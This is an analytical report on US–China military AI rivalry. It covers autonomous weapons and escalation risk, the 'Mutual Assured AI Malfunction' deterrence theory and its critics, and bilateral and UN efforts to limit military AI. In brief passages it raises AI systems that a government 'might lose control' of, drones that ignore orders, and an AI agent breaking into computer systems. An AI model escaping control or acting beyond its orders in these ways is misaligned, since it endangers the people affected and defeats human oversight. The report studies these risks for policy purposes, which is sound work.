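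A country can also respond by building new weapons. RAND's report on the workshops describes Status-6, a Russian underwater drone that would carry a nuclear weapon across the ocean after an American first strike. Radio signals travel badly underwater, so the drone would have to find its own way past American defences.

Robotic forces could make these fears worse in a conventional war. American underwater drones that hunted Chinese attack submarines around Taiwan might also find ones that carry nuclear missiles. Chinese leaders would then have to guess whether the United States was defending Taiwan or preparing a nuclear strike, because the drones' behaviour might look the same in both cases.

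### Which mechanisms have experimental support?

| Mechanism | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Losing a machine costs less than losing people | Lin-Greenberg's seven games and survey of 158 officers, which found more restraint after a loss |
| Machines move faster than people can consult | RAND's single game, with no comparison group |
| Two automated systems interact unexpectedly | Mostly argument; RAND's players misread an AI's plan, which is a different problem |
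| Nobody can tell whether an act was ordered | Accidents in Payne's simulations, but no test with human players |
| Striking first is an advantage | Argument, and experience with older weapons |

The best-supported mechanism can therefore reduce the danger or increase it. The others are plausible, but nobody knows how likely they are to turn an incident into a war. Researchers could learn more by repeating Lamparth and colleagues' game with players on the Chinese side. Some teams would hear that an American sailor had killed the militia crews, and others that a machine had. Each team would then have to decide whether to believe it was an accident.

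## Does fear hold the two powers back?

Commanders have selfish reasons to distrust autonomous weapons. Software that mistakes a fishing boat for an attacker may also mistake a friendly ship for an enemy, and a drone that ignores its orders is useless in battle. Competition could therefore make militaries more careful, because they want robots that help them win. Each government also has to consider that if its AI project threatened to give it a decisive lead, its rival might attack the project. There is some evidence of how far both militaries trust their own machines, but the fear of such an attack is still mostly theoretical, because nobody has built the kind of AI that would provoke one.

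### Chinese doubts about military AI

CSET's study of Chinese defence writing found that many officers, engineers and academics had misgivings about AI they could not trust. They feared it might start or escalate a war, kill civilians or fire on Chinese forces, and they thought the PLA's testing and technical standards were too weak. CSET's *Key Takeaways China’s Military AI Roadblocks* adds that several doubted whether the PLA could keep its networks secure and its units in contact during an intense war. Sam Bresnick, who led the research, wrote that many feared "rapid, uncontrollable" escalation, possibly even to nuclear war, according to CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*

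Many of these experts wanted the PLA to develop and use trustworthy AI, so their doubts support better engineering as much as restraint. They were not calling for a ban.

The PLA also insists on human control in its own newspaper. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles in the PLA Daily, which belongs to the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands China's armed forces. Articles that explicitly gave a human commander the final decision over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. That was little faster than the growth in articles about AI and command, which roughly tripled over the same period. Lim counted keywords in an official newspaper, so the results show what the PLA is willing to print, which may differ from what its officers believe.

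The PLA Daily mostly argues that only a person can bear responsibility for war, but it also raises practical concerns. According to FPRI (2025), a Philadelphia research institute, the newspaper warned that autonomous decision-making might struggle in fast-changing combat. About 340 articles in Lim's collection connect AI with the quality of its data. They warn that a model trained on skewed data could direct fire at secondary targets, and that a system could score well in a narrow evaluation but perform badly in the field.

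In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-related journals and newspapers. They found that many PLA decision-makers are beginning to see that integrating AI across the force will be hard and might give an enemy new weaknesses to exploit.

None of this has kept the PLA from buying AI. Probasco and colleagues found requests for it in every domain of warfare. The Washington Times (2025) reports that Larry Wortzel, an American specialist on the PLA, sees an "aggressive push" in its writings towards AI-enabled "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to destroying it. Official statements are even weaker evidence of caution. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reports that Jiang Bin, a Defence Ministry spokesman, said in March 2026 that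 all weapons must remain under human control to avoid "technological runaway". He was answering a question about the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of American AI, so he had an interest in making China look more responsible.

### The Party and the gun

The PLA belongs to the Communist Party, and Mao Zedong's rule that the Party must control the gun still applies, so the Party may have reason to fear machines that no political officer can discipline. But Lim found that articles in the PLA Daily defended human command on operational grounds more than 20 times as often as on grounds of Party control. He cautions against making too much of this. The two grounds are hard to separate in China, and officers can protect their own standing by making operational arguments.

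Xi may distrust his officers more than he distrusts military AI. In January 2026 the Defence Ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two top PLA leaders with substantial operational experience. By August only Xi and a career discipline inspector remained on the seven-member Central Military Commission. The leadership may want AI advice partly to make up for weak officers, so the Party's wish for control could lead to more automation.

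Lim thinks this bet could fail because of bad data. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a reason to exaggerate how ready their units are, and software that advises commanders would learn from their reports. New disciplinary rules at the end of 2025 warned against "false war-preparedness" and fabricated training results. The PLA Daily discusses both false reporting and poor AI data, but Lim found no article that connected the purges with the data. Programs that recognise ships in images or submarines in sonar recordings are less exposed to this problem because they learn mainly from sensors.

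This also weakens the reliability argument. Commanders will be cautious about faulty software only if someone tells them about the faults.

### American doubts and fewer testers

Steckler makes the American version of the argument, warning that the Pentagon could endanger soldiers and make conflict more likely if it gutted its testing capacity or carelessly handed lethal decisions to machines. He wants the military to do more red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail, and to reward soldiers who report what doesn't work.

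The Pentagon, however, has halved the staff of its independent testing office. The remaining testers will probably find fewer faults, so units may receive weapons they trust too much. If soldiers know the tests were not thorough, they may instead leave the weapons in storage. Either outcome would be bad for a military that wants to win, which supports Steckler's case for testing. But the staff cuts show that self-interest does not guarantee that a military will test its weapons well.

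It is hard to find clear cases of either military holding back a weapon because it might not obey, partly because both keep test results secret. In 2025, after two drone boats collided during a US Navy test off California, the Pentagon paused a contract for some of the software used to control such boats, Reuters reported. Technical faults also held back Replicator. But the Pentagon then asked for far more money for autonomous weapons, so the failures did not change its goal. No comparable Chinese case appears to be public.

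### When caution gives way

How much risk a commander accepts depends on the alternative. Suppose jamming would stop 90 out of 100 remotely controlled drones, and the other 10 would hit enemy ships. With autonomous software, 50 would hit ships, but three of those would hit friendly or civilian ones. Those three mistakes would be a disaster on a peacetime patrol, but during an invasion a commander might accept them to get 37 more hits on the enemy.

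A major war would put pressure on tests and reviews, and political deadlines can do the same in peacetime. Hegseth's new command for robotic warfare, for example, has a deadline of October 2027. Lim reports that some analysts think Zhang and Liu fell out with Xi over the pace of China's military modernisation, though the reason for their removal remains uncertain. If those analysts are right, a Chinese general who advises patience takes a serious personal risk.

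The two powers will probably stay cautious longest where a mistake would do the most harm. Horowitz (2026) points out that one can plausibly argue that AI will make nuclear war less likely, though many writers assume the opposite. If leaders recognise the added risks, they may decide more carefully whether to rely on algorithms or people for early warning and nuclear strikes.

Reliability cannot remove every danger, however, since two well-tested drones from rival forces could still provoke each other, as in the Taiwan Strait example.

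### How Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would work

A country that fully trusted its own AI might still hold back for fear of what its rival would do. In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and then Scale AI head Alexandr Wang built a theory of deterrence on this fear, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) later defended it against critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

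The theory is easiest to follow with an example. Suppose an American company is about to hand its research over to thousands of AI systems, which will design their own successors without human involvement. Hendrycks and Khoja call this an "intelligence recursion" and consider it the most plausible route to AI dominance. Events might then unfold as follows:

1. Chinese intelligence learns of the plan from spies, hacked networks or the activity at a large data centre.
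2. China's leaders conclude that the United States might soon be able to overcome even their nuclear weapons, or might lose control of its AI. Either would threaten China's survival.
3. China warns Washington and covertly corrupts part of the company's work.
4. If the company carries on, China moves to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres and perhaps on other targets.
5. American leaders foresee all this, expect the bid to fail and decide not to make it. China's leaders hold back for the same reason.

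Both countries could keep developing AI, but neither would try to leap ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja see this as a step towards inspections and enforceable agreements, because a government that expects sabotage has a reason to show its rival that it is not trying to leap ahead.

MAIM needs four conditions:

- Each state can see what the other's AI projects are doing.
- Both can recognise the point at which a project becomes intolerable.
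- Sabotage works well enough to make a bid look hopeless.
- The two governments can keep an act of sabotage from growing into a war.

China must also believe the threat is real. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy research institute IAPS, starts from the premise that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence. The size of the gap between the two countries matters, so an American lead of one week might change little. According to most of the reports Mazarr cites in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Chinese experts do not currently expect a sudden and profound disadvantage. MAIM therefore has little support as a description of how the two governments behave today, though it might still describe what they would do later.

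### Seeing a data centre and knowing what it does

Large data centres are hard to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that they cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to go underground easily, and that security at most AI companies is lax enough for foreign spies to get in. Wildeford and Delaney reply in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that developers might spread the work across many sites or find ways to conceal their data centres.

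The more serious difficulty is that satellite images of a building don't show what the model inside it can do. David Abecassis notes in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that even developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities. A model can also improve considerably after its main training, when engineers refine it and give it new tools. A foreign government would have to judge all this from stolen documents and conversations. This difficulty is the central objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*.

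Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hoped that the threat of sabotage would persuade rivals to accept inspections. Abecassis, whose essay does not represent the views of MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) as a whole, finds this circular because China would need inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but would get them only if the threat already worked. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that ordinary espionage can support a crude form of deterrence at first, and inspections can improve it later. That sequence is plausible, but a government would be most likely to misread its rival and strike too soon during the crude stage.

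### Where is the red line?

Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as the red line. Abecassis objects that a rival who waited until then would have almost no time left, since research might accelerate very quickly. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts put superintelligence months to years after AI research is fully automated.

A second objection, which does not depend on speed, is that companies automate research gradually, so there may never be a day on which it becomes "fully" automatic. An American company could give its AI a few more tasks each month, and no single month's change would seem worth a war. Wildeford and Delaney, like Abecassis, call this problem "salami slicing".

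Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has brought down the American power grid. But vague lines work better against sudden attacks than against gradual progress. A rival that blacks out a country knows it has done something extreme, while a company that moves from 80% to 85% automated research may not think it has done anything unusual, and its government may not know about it.

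### Would sabotage stop a project or only delay it?

Engineers save copies of a model as they train it. If a saboteur corrupts the training, the engineers can go back to an earlier copy and lose only the work done since then. Damaged hardware takes longer to repair, but it is difficult to destroy thoroughly. According to MIRI's essay, even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games about superintelligence, Abecassis often saw the United States and China sabotage each other covertly, which slowed both but stopped neither. He acknowledges that the sample was small.

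Missiles would do more damage, but they would have to hit many targets. Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND concluded that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think this overlooks easier targets. They argue that the supply chains for advanced AI chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Chips already in use would keep running, however, so blocking new ones would help most if done early.

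A simple calculation shows why it matters so much whether sabotage stops a bid for dominance or only delays it. Suppose that, compared with not trying, a state gains 100 if its bid succeeds and loses 10 if it fails. On average, the state gains from trying unless sabotage stops the bid at least 91% of the time.

| What a failed bid costs | How often sabotage must work to deter the bid |
|---|---|
| 0 | Always |
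| 10 | 91% |
| 110 | 48% |

The RAND researchers' argument corresponds roughly to the first row. A state loses its programme whether it gives it up or a rival destroys it, so it loses little more by trying. The last row adds a punishment worth 100, such as attacks on other industries or military bases. Less reliable sabotage would then be enough to deter the state, but only because the rival had threatened something much closer to war. Abecassis reaches the same conclusion by argument and considers it a central weakness of MAIM.

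Leaders do not always choose the option with the best average outcome, and he accepts that a cautious government might refuse to gamble even at good odds. Hendrycks and Khoja add that deterrence can be useful even if it does not stop a project. A company that expects sabotage must spend money on protection, and may choose a slower method that alarms its rivals less.

### Could they control the escalation?

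A threat of sabotage also has to be believable. In 2018 the first Trump administration said in its nuclear posture review that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney argue that China might therefore rather risk American dominance than risk sabotaging an American AI project, especially with missiles. American leaders might guess this and treat a Chinese warning as a bluff.

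Mazarr and his RAND colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each government watches the other almost to the point of paranoia. A side that reached superintelligence before its rival struck might be able to block the attack, so the rival would have a reason to strike early, on poor evidence.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from any race to superintelligence. They argue that a frightened government might attack even if no one had written a theory of deterrence, and that a known series of milder steps would at least give both sides a chance to stop. They are right that the danger exists without MAIM. But a government that has publicly promised to act loses credibility if it does nothing, so a formal policy could push leaders into an attack they would otherwise have avoided.

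They compare this with American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme by force, which show that a powerful state may attack a project it considers intolerable. However, Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to respond, whereas the United States and China both have them.

### Why nuclear deterrence was simpler

The name MAIM recalls the mutually assured destruction of the Cold War. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, including an unmistakable red line, visible attacks, a known attacker, and weapons that could survive an attack and be used to retaliate. They find that most of the seven are either absent or uncertain for AI.

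| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What each side watches | Missiles and bombers that satellites can count | Data centres that satellites can count, and models that they cannot assess |
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | A project that looks likely to give the rival dominance |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What the response does | Destroys the attacker's country | Delays or destroys an AI project |
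| Chance that it works | Close to certain, because some weapons would survive | Unknown |

Missiles were not always easy to count. In the 1950s, the United States overestimated how many the Soviet Union had. But missiles are at least physical objects that can be counted, and a software update does not change their destructive power.

Hendrycks and Khoja say the comparison was meant only to explain the idea. MAIM does not require retaliation, because the sabotage comes first, and it does not require anyone to know who was responsible. A company can fear that its data centre will fail without knowing which country would cause it. This answers some of Wildeford and Delaney's objections, particularly the one about identifying attackers. It does not answer Mazarr's objection that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. In his view, neither side attacked the other during the Cold War because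 neither could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on the threat of a first strike.

### Exposed or protected?

The disagreement leads to opposite advice about data centres. Under MAIM, governments should avoid hardening them against sabotage in ways that look like preparation for a bid for AI dominance. RAND's researchers want them better protected. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, while the United States hides, disperses and defends its computing power and prepares the rest of society for AI-enabled attacks. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, also want to make the AI industry resilient, drawing on the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry.

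Cold War history gives some support to both views. The superpowers protected their weapons by hiding them in submarines, but in 1972 they agreed to limit missile defences, which left their cities exposed. Hendrycks and Khoja treat a data centre more like a city, whose exposure discourages aggression, while Mazarr treats it more like a submarine, whose safety makes a first strike pointless.

Mazarr's plan suits the world he expects, in which AI improves in many small, uneven steps. If one country instead makes a sudden leap, a well-protected project would be what its rival feared. Hidden and scattered data centres would also make it harder for either government to check the other's promises. Abecassis would avoid part of this problem by setting the limit much earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of compute, which outsiders can monitor more easily than a model's abilities.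 This would slow progress in useful AI as well as dangerous AI.

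## What limits have the two governments agreed?

Agreements could reduce the danger without threats of sabotage. American and Chinese leaders have made several promises about AI since 2024, but none is legally binding, and there is no public evidence that either country has changed a weapons programme because of them.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and announced no results. On 16 November that year, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government mentioned this in its own account of the meeting, but they set up no inspections or penalties.

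Neither side gave up much by making the promise. American policy had required human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons since at least 2022, and few leaders want a machine that could start a nuclear war without them. China's agreement was more notable, since it had suspended arms control talks four months earlier over American arms sales to Taiwan. The statement does not cover early-warning software.

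A year later the United States voted against a UN resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. The eight opponents also included Russia, France and Britain, but not China, according to *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, a newsletter from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. The vote left the Lima promise in place, but it suggests that Washington did not want other countries to build on it.

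### One dialogue with two names

At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi planned joint bodies for trade and investment but published no detailed commitment on AI. At their Washington summit in September, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not only AI far more capable than people. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text does not use it. The two texts otherwise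 match almost word for word, so the different names probably do not reflect a disagreement about what the talks cover.

Both texts left out the practical details. According to the Greek technology site InfoCom, the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other. Trump had said before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

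### Did the November exchange take place?

Under the September texts, another exchange was due by November. Trump and Xi met that deadline themselves by discussing AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that the two sides would share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). By early December, neither government appeared to have published any such methods, a record of a separate expert meeting, or an announcement that the incident channel was working.

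The main reported result is an agreement on military AI. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave a less specific account, saying Xi had told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither government has defined a "major" operation or explained how anyone would monitor the agreement (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

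Bessent also described the agreement more broadly, saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. This broader version could rule out a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles by itself. Under the narrower version, an admiral could order thousands of autonomous drones into the Taiwan Strait and let each choose its own targets, because a person launched the operation. Neither military has announced plans for operations that no person orders, so the narrower version would restrict nothing that either is publicly building.

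### Votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its resolutions are not binding, but the votes show governments' positions. The United Nations' record of the first committee vote shows 164 countries in favour, five against and eight abstaining. The United States voted in favour and China abstained.

Both did the same in 2024, when only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) notes that many of the abstaining countries, which also included India, Israel and Ukraine, were investing heavily in military AI.

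The 2025 resolution passed by 164 votes to six, with seven abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). The United States appears to have joined the opponents that year. It also voted against a separate resolution on military AI that it had supported in 2024, saying the text risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path". These changes followed Trump's return to office, and his administration's general hostility to international rules on AI seems to explain them better than any particular Chinese action does.

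The resolutions have become a little stronger. The 2025 resolution asked governments to finish preparing the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations", according to the United Nations. In October 2026, 163 countries backed a call to negotiate such an agreement.

Both governments have also stopped endorsing the voluntary commitments made at a series of summits on responsible military AI. In The Hague in 2023, both endorsed a general call for responsible use. In Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed a list of principles and China did not. In February 2026, the summit in A Coruña, Spain, produced a declaration that called for measures such as clear chains of command, risk assessments and thorough testing. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed it. Neither the United States nor China did, although it was not binding.

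### The review conference in Geneva

The most detailed talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members. Governments have used it to restrict particular weapons, including blinding lasers, which they banned in 1995 before any army had used them widely. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

In September 2026 the convention's expert group agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons. It also wrote that complying with the law of war requires human judgement and control, but it allowed people to exercise that control before using the weapon as well as during the attack. A commander might therefore meet the requirement without approving each attack, as under the Pentagon's directive.

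Before the November review conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. They wanted to finish within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The effort failed shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November, after an all-night session.

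Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference chose "develop" instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts now have two years to draft an instrument and can recommend that it be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Since the experts must also agree by consensus, the countries that blocked a treaty in November can block one again.

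Rivalry between the United States and China was one obstacle, but The Guardian attributed the final breakdown to Russia, which is using drones in a war it does not want to lose. Russia's objection would have stopped a treaty even if Washington and Beijing had both wanted one.

### What each government would ban

In 2018 China said it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not their development. It has since listed five features of the weapons it considers unacceptable. Its wording implies that a weapon would be banned only if it had all five, and hardly any weapon would. The table applies the features to a drone that hunts for tanks in a chosen area and lets its operator call it back.

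| Feature of an unacceptable weapon | Does the drone have it? |
|---|---|
| It is lethal | Yes |
| No person intervenes or has control at any point in its task | Yes, unless the operator steps in |
| Nobody can stop it once it has started | No, because the operator can call it back |
| It kills indiscriminately | No, if it can recognise tanks |
| It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expect | No, if its software stays the same |

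The drone is an autonomous weapon system by the American definition, but China would not ban it. A weapon that nobody can stop and that kills at random would be of little use to any army. China can therefore support a ban without giving up anything the People's Liberation Army (PLA) is likely to want. China's position may also reflect the PLA's real fear of uncontrollable machines.

The United States has been more open about opposing a ban. Successive administrations have argued that the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks, whatever the weapon, and that more precise weapons might spare civilians. The Biden administration preferred voluntary principles and published a set in 2023. More than 50 countries endorsed them, but China did not. The Trump administration went further in September 2025, when its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United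 States rejected centralised global governance of AI.

The argument from existing law is partly right, because an officer who sends a drone into a crowded market already breaks the law. But existing law does not settle how long a drone may search on its own or how much an officer must know about its software before launching it, and a treaty could settle both.

### Software that changes after the inspection

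Even governments that agreed on a definition would struggle to check whether others were obeying it. Suppose inspectors found that 1,000 drones each needed an operator's approval to attack. That night, an engineer could remove this requirement from all of them with a software update that left their appearance unchanged.

Inspecting a drone's software would not help for long, since the owner could replace the software afterwards. The inspection would also help a rival defeat the drone. A government could also build drones that can find and follow targets by themselves, comply in peacetime by requiring human approval for every shot, and drop that requirement on the first day of a war.

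Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, physicists who work on arms control, proposed a partial solution in 2013. Each weapon would record what its sensors detected and the order to attack. A computer would then generate a short code from the record, and the government would send the code to an international body. If someone later alleged an illegal attack, inspectors could ask for the full record and check it against the code, which would no longer match if anyone had altered the record. This could show that someone had approved the attack, though not whether they had thought about it. It would also not cover drones that a government kept secret.

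### Ships that stopped playing chicken

Another approach is to limit what machines do when they meet, regardless of what is inside them. The best precedent is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972 after their ships and aircraft had repeatedly harassed each other in the 1960s. In May 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan.

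Under the agreement, ships had to stay far enough apart to avoid collisions and could not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other. Each side also had to use agreed signals and warn sailors of dangerous exercises. Naval officers met every year to review the latest complaints, usually without publicity. The agreement did not limit how many ships either country could build. Neither country needed inspectors, because a captain could see whether the other ship was too close.

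Dangerous encounters became less frequent but did not end. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea during a dispute over whether the American ships had a right to be there. But the annual meetings continued through several crises, including the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The agreement lasted mainly because both navies sailed all over the world and neither wanted to lose ships.

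Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested a similar agreement for autonomous vehicles in 2021. It might set a minimum distance, require markings that show a boat is uncrewed, and specify what a vehicle should do if it loses its radio link, such as slow down and turn away. In the hypothetical Taiwan Strait clash described earlier, a drone treated jamming as an attack and fired. A minimum distance could have prevented the encounter, and a rule on lost links could have stopped the drone from firing. A navy could install the same rules in every uncrewed boat, whereas a human captain may ignore them.

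A rival might exploit such rules. If American boats always turned away at 500 metres, Chinese boats could herd them out of an area without firing. The rules would therefore have to specify which vehicle gives way, as the ordinary rules of the sea do.

The United States and China already have a weaker version of the 1972 US–Soviet agreement, a non-binding memorandum from 2014 that was written for crewed ships and aircraft, not robots. Both the 1972 agreement and the current law of the sea define a warship partly by its crew, so the legal status of an uncrewed boat is unsettled. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship seized an American underwater drone off the Philippines and kept it for five days.

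China has less interest in such rules than the Soviet Union had, because most encounters take place near China's coast. Chinese officials have compared the rules to a seat belt for a speeding driver, meaning that they would make it safer for American forces to operate where China doesn't want them. In August 2022 China suspended regular talks on safety at sea after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and the talks did not resume until April 2024. China may value these rules more as its navy sails further from home.

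### Hotlines, nuclear systems and chips

An incident channel would also avoid the verification problem, since a government could use it without revealing how its weapons work. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes what experts think it would need. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other and assign technical staff to the job. One likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent breaking into a computer system in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

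The United States has no federal law that requires such reports, although New York's RAISE Act will soon require them. A hotline also works only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. A government that receives a warning must also decide whether to believe it. Routine reports about small incidents would help, because each side could learn before a crisis how honest the other's reports usually were.

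Governments could extend the Lima promise by barring AI from giving launch orders and by pledging not to hack each other's nuclear command systems. They could not verify either promise well. But most would have little reason to break the first, because a country gains little from letting software launch its missiles unless it fears that an attack could kill its leaders first. Hacking is harder to rule out, because spies want to know what the other side is planning, and the country they hack may not be able to tell espionage from preparations for an attack.

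Chips are easier to check than software because they are physical objects that come from only a few factories. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed in 2023 that AI chips occasionally store a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors could take a random sample of chips and compare the snapshots with what the company had reported. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them, or 1%, for a banned project. If inspectors examine 300 at random, the chance that they find at least one of the 10,000 is:

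1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The method works only if the register is complete. Smuggled chips would be missing from it, and China is making more of its own chips, so inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories. The United States would have to accept inspections of its own data centres, which neither Republicans nor Democrats appear ready to do.

Counting chips could limit the training of frontier models but would do little about drones, which need far less compute. Rules for encounters could limit how drones are used, though they would do little about model training. These rules look easier to achieve, because each navy could see violations for itself and neither would have to give up a weapon.

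### Surveillance and extraction

None of the agreements between the two governments appears to limit surveillance of their own people. In 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama agreed not to steal companies' secrets through hacking, and the September and November 2026 summits dealt with the risks and military use of AI.

Two non-binding UN documents address surveillance. In 2021 the members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, adopted a recommendation that AI should not be used for mass surveillance or for scoring citizens' behaviour. China accepted it, but the United States was not a member at the time. In March 2024 both countries joined a consensus in the General Assembly that states should not use AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. China has expanded its AI policing since then, which suggests that the documents have had little effect there.

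The two governments' agreement on minerals covers only trade. The rare-earth truce suspends some export restrictions, and at the September summit officials were still working to bring Chinese shipments back to what InfoCom calls appropriate levels. The truce is meant to keep supplies moving, which if anything encourages more mining. No bilateral agreement limits how much either country extracts, how much electricity its data centres use or how much damage its suppliers may do in places such as Myanmar.
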